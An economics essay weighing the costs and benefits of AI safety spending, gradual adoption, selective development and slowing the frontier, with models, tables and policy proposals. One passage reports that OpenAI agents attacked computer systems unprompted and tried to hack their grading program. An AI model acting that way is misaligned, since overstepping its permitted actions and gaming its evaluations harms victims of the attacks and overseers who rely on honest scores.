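Calculations of how much risk to accept for AI's benefits usually treat the risk as fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their systems, and he thinks the right choices could make it very small. Each way of lowering it has drawbacks, however, and some would give up much more of the gain than others.

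### Paying for safety

To work out how much society should spend, Jones starts with the value to each American of avoiding a 1% risk of death, which is $100,000. Spread over two decades, that is 5% to 6% of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with COVID-19, which he says carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity to avoid the virus, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. But the pandemic was short, and Jones acknowledges little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, while nobody knows how much a dollar of AI safety research would reduce the risk.

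The 5% figure is therefore an upper limit, the most that would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones builds a model in which the remaining risk is:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^S]

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and S is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one year of GDP would remove. In his main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, the danger arrives in ten years, and people care only about their own lives. The table shows the best level of spending he finds when he changes one assumption at a time.

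| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

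These results look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The error seems to arise because Jones's March 2025 draft measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With matching units, the main case justifies no spending, and 15.8% a year would be right only for a starting risk of 10%. If people also valued one future generation, a 1% risk would justify about 5% of GDP a year.

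Smaller budgets are much easier to defend. In his May 2026 slides, Jones says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, a third of 1% of American GDP. That is about $300 per American, so each year's spending would break even if it reduced the risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. It would still not break even in the model's main case, which assumes that removing a quarter of the risk takes a whole year of national output. The first $100 billion could plausibly reduce the risk by more per dollar than that, since it would fund the most promising work.

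There is no reliable total for what the world spends now, and Jones lists both current spending and its effectiveness as open questions. The public amounts are small by comparison. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost about a thousandth of the $100 billion.

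Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. American investment in data centres is currently about $840 billion a year, so a 12% tax on all of it would raise $100 billion a year if investment didn't fall. The tax would probably reduce investment somewhat, which would also slow AI development.

### Adopting AI gradually

A society that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can start by using it in a few places. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how quickly the rest of the economy should follow. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and some industries that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots if they turned out to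 harm children's learning.

An industry should switch to the new technology when:

yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of getting stuck × loss from getting stuck

The gain from the new technology grows as it improves, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology would then get stuck with it, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

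| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Industries using the technology, if it grows by 2.6% | If it grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Perhaps surprisingly, the better technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes it worse to get stuck with the technology. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, and a short delay at the start loses little of that value.

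The case for going slowly depends on harms being both large and hard to reverse. If every industry could return to the old technology, each should switch to the new one as soon as it was better. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse. They also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, a few industries should adopt it first as an experiment.

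The model has further limits when applied to AI. It requires growth to stay below the discount rate, 4% in the example, so it can't describe explosive growth. It leaves out people who would die waiting for a cure. It also counts only the harm from using a technology, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do damage before any bank or hospital had adopted it.

Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-written disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax could correct this if regulators knew the likely damage in each industry. A simpler option, which they call a regulatory sandbox, is to let low-risk industries use the technology freely and make high-risk ones wait until it has proved fairly safe.

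Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Such liability would let safe uses go ahead without delay. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could award damages after human extinction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that AI needs regulation as well as liability.

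### Keeping the safer systems

Selective development would limit the kinds of AI that companies build, whereas a sandbox limits where people use AI. Companies could keep improving systems for medicine and office work while holding back the abilities most likely to cause a catastrophe, such as designing viruses or building more powerful AI without human involvement. How much of the gain would remain depends on what existing and specialised systems can do.

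Narrow AI systems can already do a lot in medicine. The software in the Swedish breast cancer trial only reads mammograms, and Insilico found rentosertib's target in 2019, before capable chatbots existed. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, can't plan a cyberattack. AI that helped hospitals find patients for clinical trials would not need to be superhuman either. But Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in a decade depends on AI that can do everything a biologist does, and selective development might rule out such AI.

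The figures from Anthropic's scenarios allow a rough estimate of the economic gain if AI stopped improving. In mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of all work and made people 35% to 57% more productive where they used it. If people came to use it for all of that 14%, TFP would rise by 2.5% to 3.8%, assuming a labour share of 0.6. This is at least four times the gain Acemoglu forecast and close to that in Anthropic's substantial scenario for 2030, but less than a third of that in its extreme scenario. The true figure could be higher, since people keep finding new uses for existing systems.

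Selective development would therefore keep most of the gain that cautious forecasters expect but lose most of what optimists expect. It would also reduce the extra benefit of building the more dangerous systems. Jones's risk cutoffs compare AI with ordinary growth, but if safer systems could produce a cure for cancer, that cure would no longer be a reason to accept the risk from the dangerous ones.

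The two are hard to tell apart, because a specialised system isn't necessarily safe. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described setting a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. General abilities are even harder to divide. A model that writes good software for a hospital can probably also write software for an attacker, or for training the next model.

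Governments can at least restrict particular models. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then limited access to OpenAI's. Restricting access reduces misuse, but the company can still use the model in its own research.

### Slowing the frontier

Slowing the development of the most capable systems would address that problem directly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They want the option of slowing down but don't say when anyone should use it.

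In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown to begin, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study.

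His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company. It also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

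The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

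| What waiting periods would delay | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers mean little. But even the longest delay in the table is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

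*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because one company can lose much of its lead from a delay that hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

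Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If China refused, they would have the companies resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a similar plan for a verified slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of one year.

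Others want development to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had understood Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Such a ban would leave today's AI in use, so it would give up about the same benefits as selective development.

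For people alive today, a long delay is worthwhile only if it greatly improves safety. If superintelligence would have prevented all deaths, then by Bostrom's count a 126-day delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to save as many lives as are lost during the delay. A ten-year delay has to lower it by 7.5 points, which is impossible if the risk is 5% but quite plausible if it is 30%.

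### What would a slowdown give up?

The US government has mostly argued against restraint. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

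Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls data centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40% of the stock market to AI. A sudden stop could therefore cause a recession. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had already spoken against the idea.

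A delay could sacrifice less of AI's benefit than it seems because, as Jones points out, weak links slow AI's benefits but not its harms. A drug must pass every stage of testing before it helps anyone, while an attacker can release a new virus without approval. The world could therefore face most of the danger in the first years of very capable AI while receiving only a small part of the benefit.

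How far a delay in AI development postpones the benefits depends on what is holding them up. Scientists in Google's survey already had a growing backlog of untested ideas, so many of them could keep busy for some time if AI stopped improving. Most companies still hardly use the AI they could buy today. In these cases, delaying better AI by a year might postpone the benefits by much less than a year. But if a cure depends on a discovery that requires better AI, the nine years of tests, trials and review can't begin until that discovery is made, so patients would wait the full extra year.

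Slowing down could also delay defenses against dangerous AI. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. If careful companies slow down and careless ones don't, the defenders may have weaker systems than the attackers. This is a reason to make everyone slow down together, or to let defenders use new models first.

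Slowing down could also let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is partly why Amodei opposes a pause. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could use some of that lead to work on safety and still be ahead, but whether this would be enough depends on how long the work takes. Amodei appears to think that a modest slowdown among democracies could make the risk very small. Lifland and his colleagues think the work would take many years, so they see no safe alternative to an agreement with China.

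### Why competitors take too much risk

Companies may race even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Suppose two companies compete for profits worth $1 trillion. They share the profits equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets 80%. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 2% if both go slowly, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. The table shows one company's expected profit.

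| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | $490 billion | $188 billion |
| Company races | $752 billion | $450 billion |

The two companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. But when both race, each expects $450 billion instead of the $490 billion it could have expected if neither raced, and everyone else faces five times the risk.

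Companies would take too much risk even without a rival, because nearly all the harm would fall on other people. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would cost a company with $1 trillion in future profits $10 billion on average. If each life is valued at $10 million, it would cost the American public $34 trillion. The people who run the company would also die in a catastrophe, but they are a tiny fraction of those at risk. Jones therefore says that AI companies do not account for the risks to everyone else.

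The same reasoning applies to countries. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A government cares about its own citizens' lives, so it has more reason than a company to be careful. But it has little reason to consider deaths abroad, and it may fear defeat by a rival more than an accident.

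The dilemma becomes easier to solve if people think the danger is very high. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 50% with one company racing and 60% with both. A company that raced against a slow rival would expect $400 billion, less than the $490 billion it could get by going slowly too. Each company would therefore prefer to go slowly if it could trust the other to do the same, but it would still race if the other did.

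A company can't create that trust alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. It says a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had done so. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside each company would help them check. American companies would also need the government's support, because some agreements to slow down together could be illegal.

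Checking rivals abroad is harder. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). However, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warn that the world still lacks the technical and political tools to slow all the leading developers at once.
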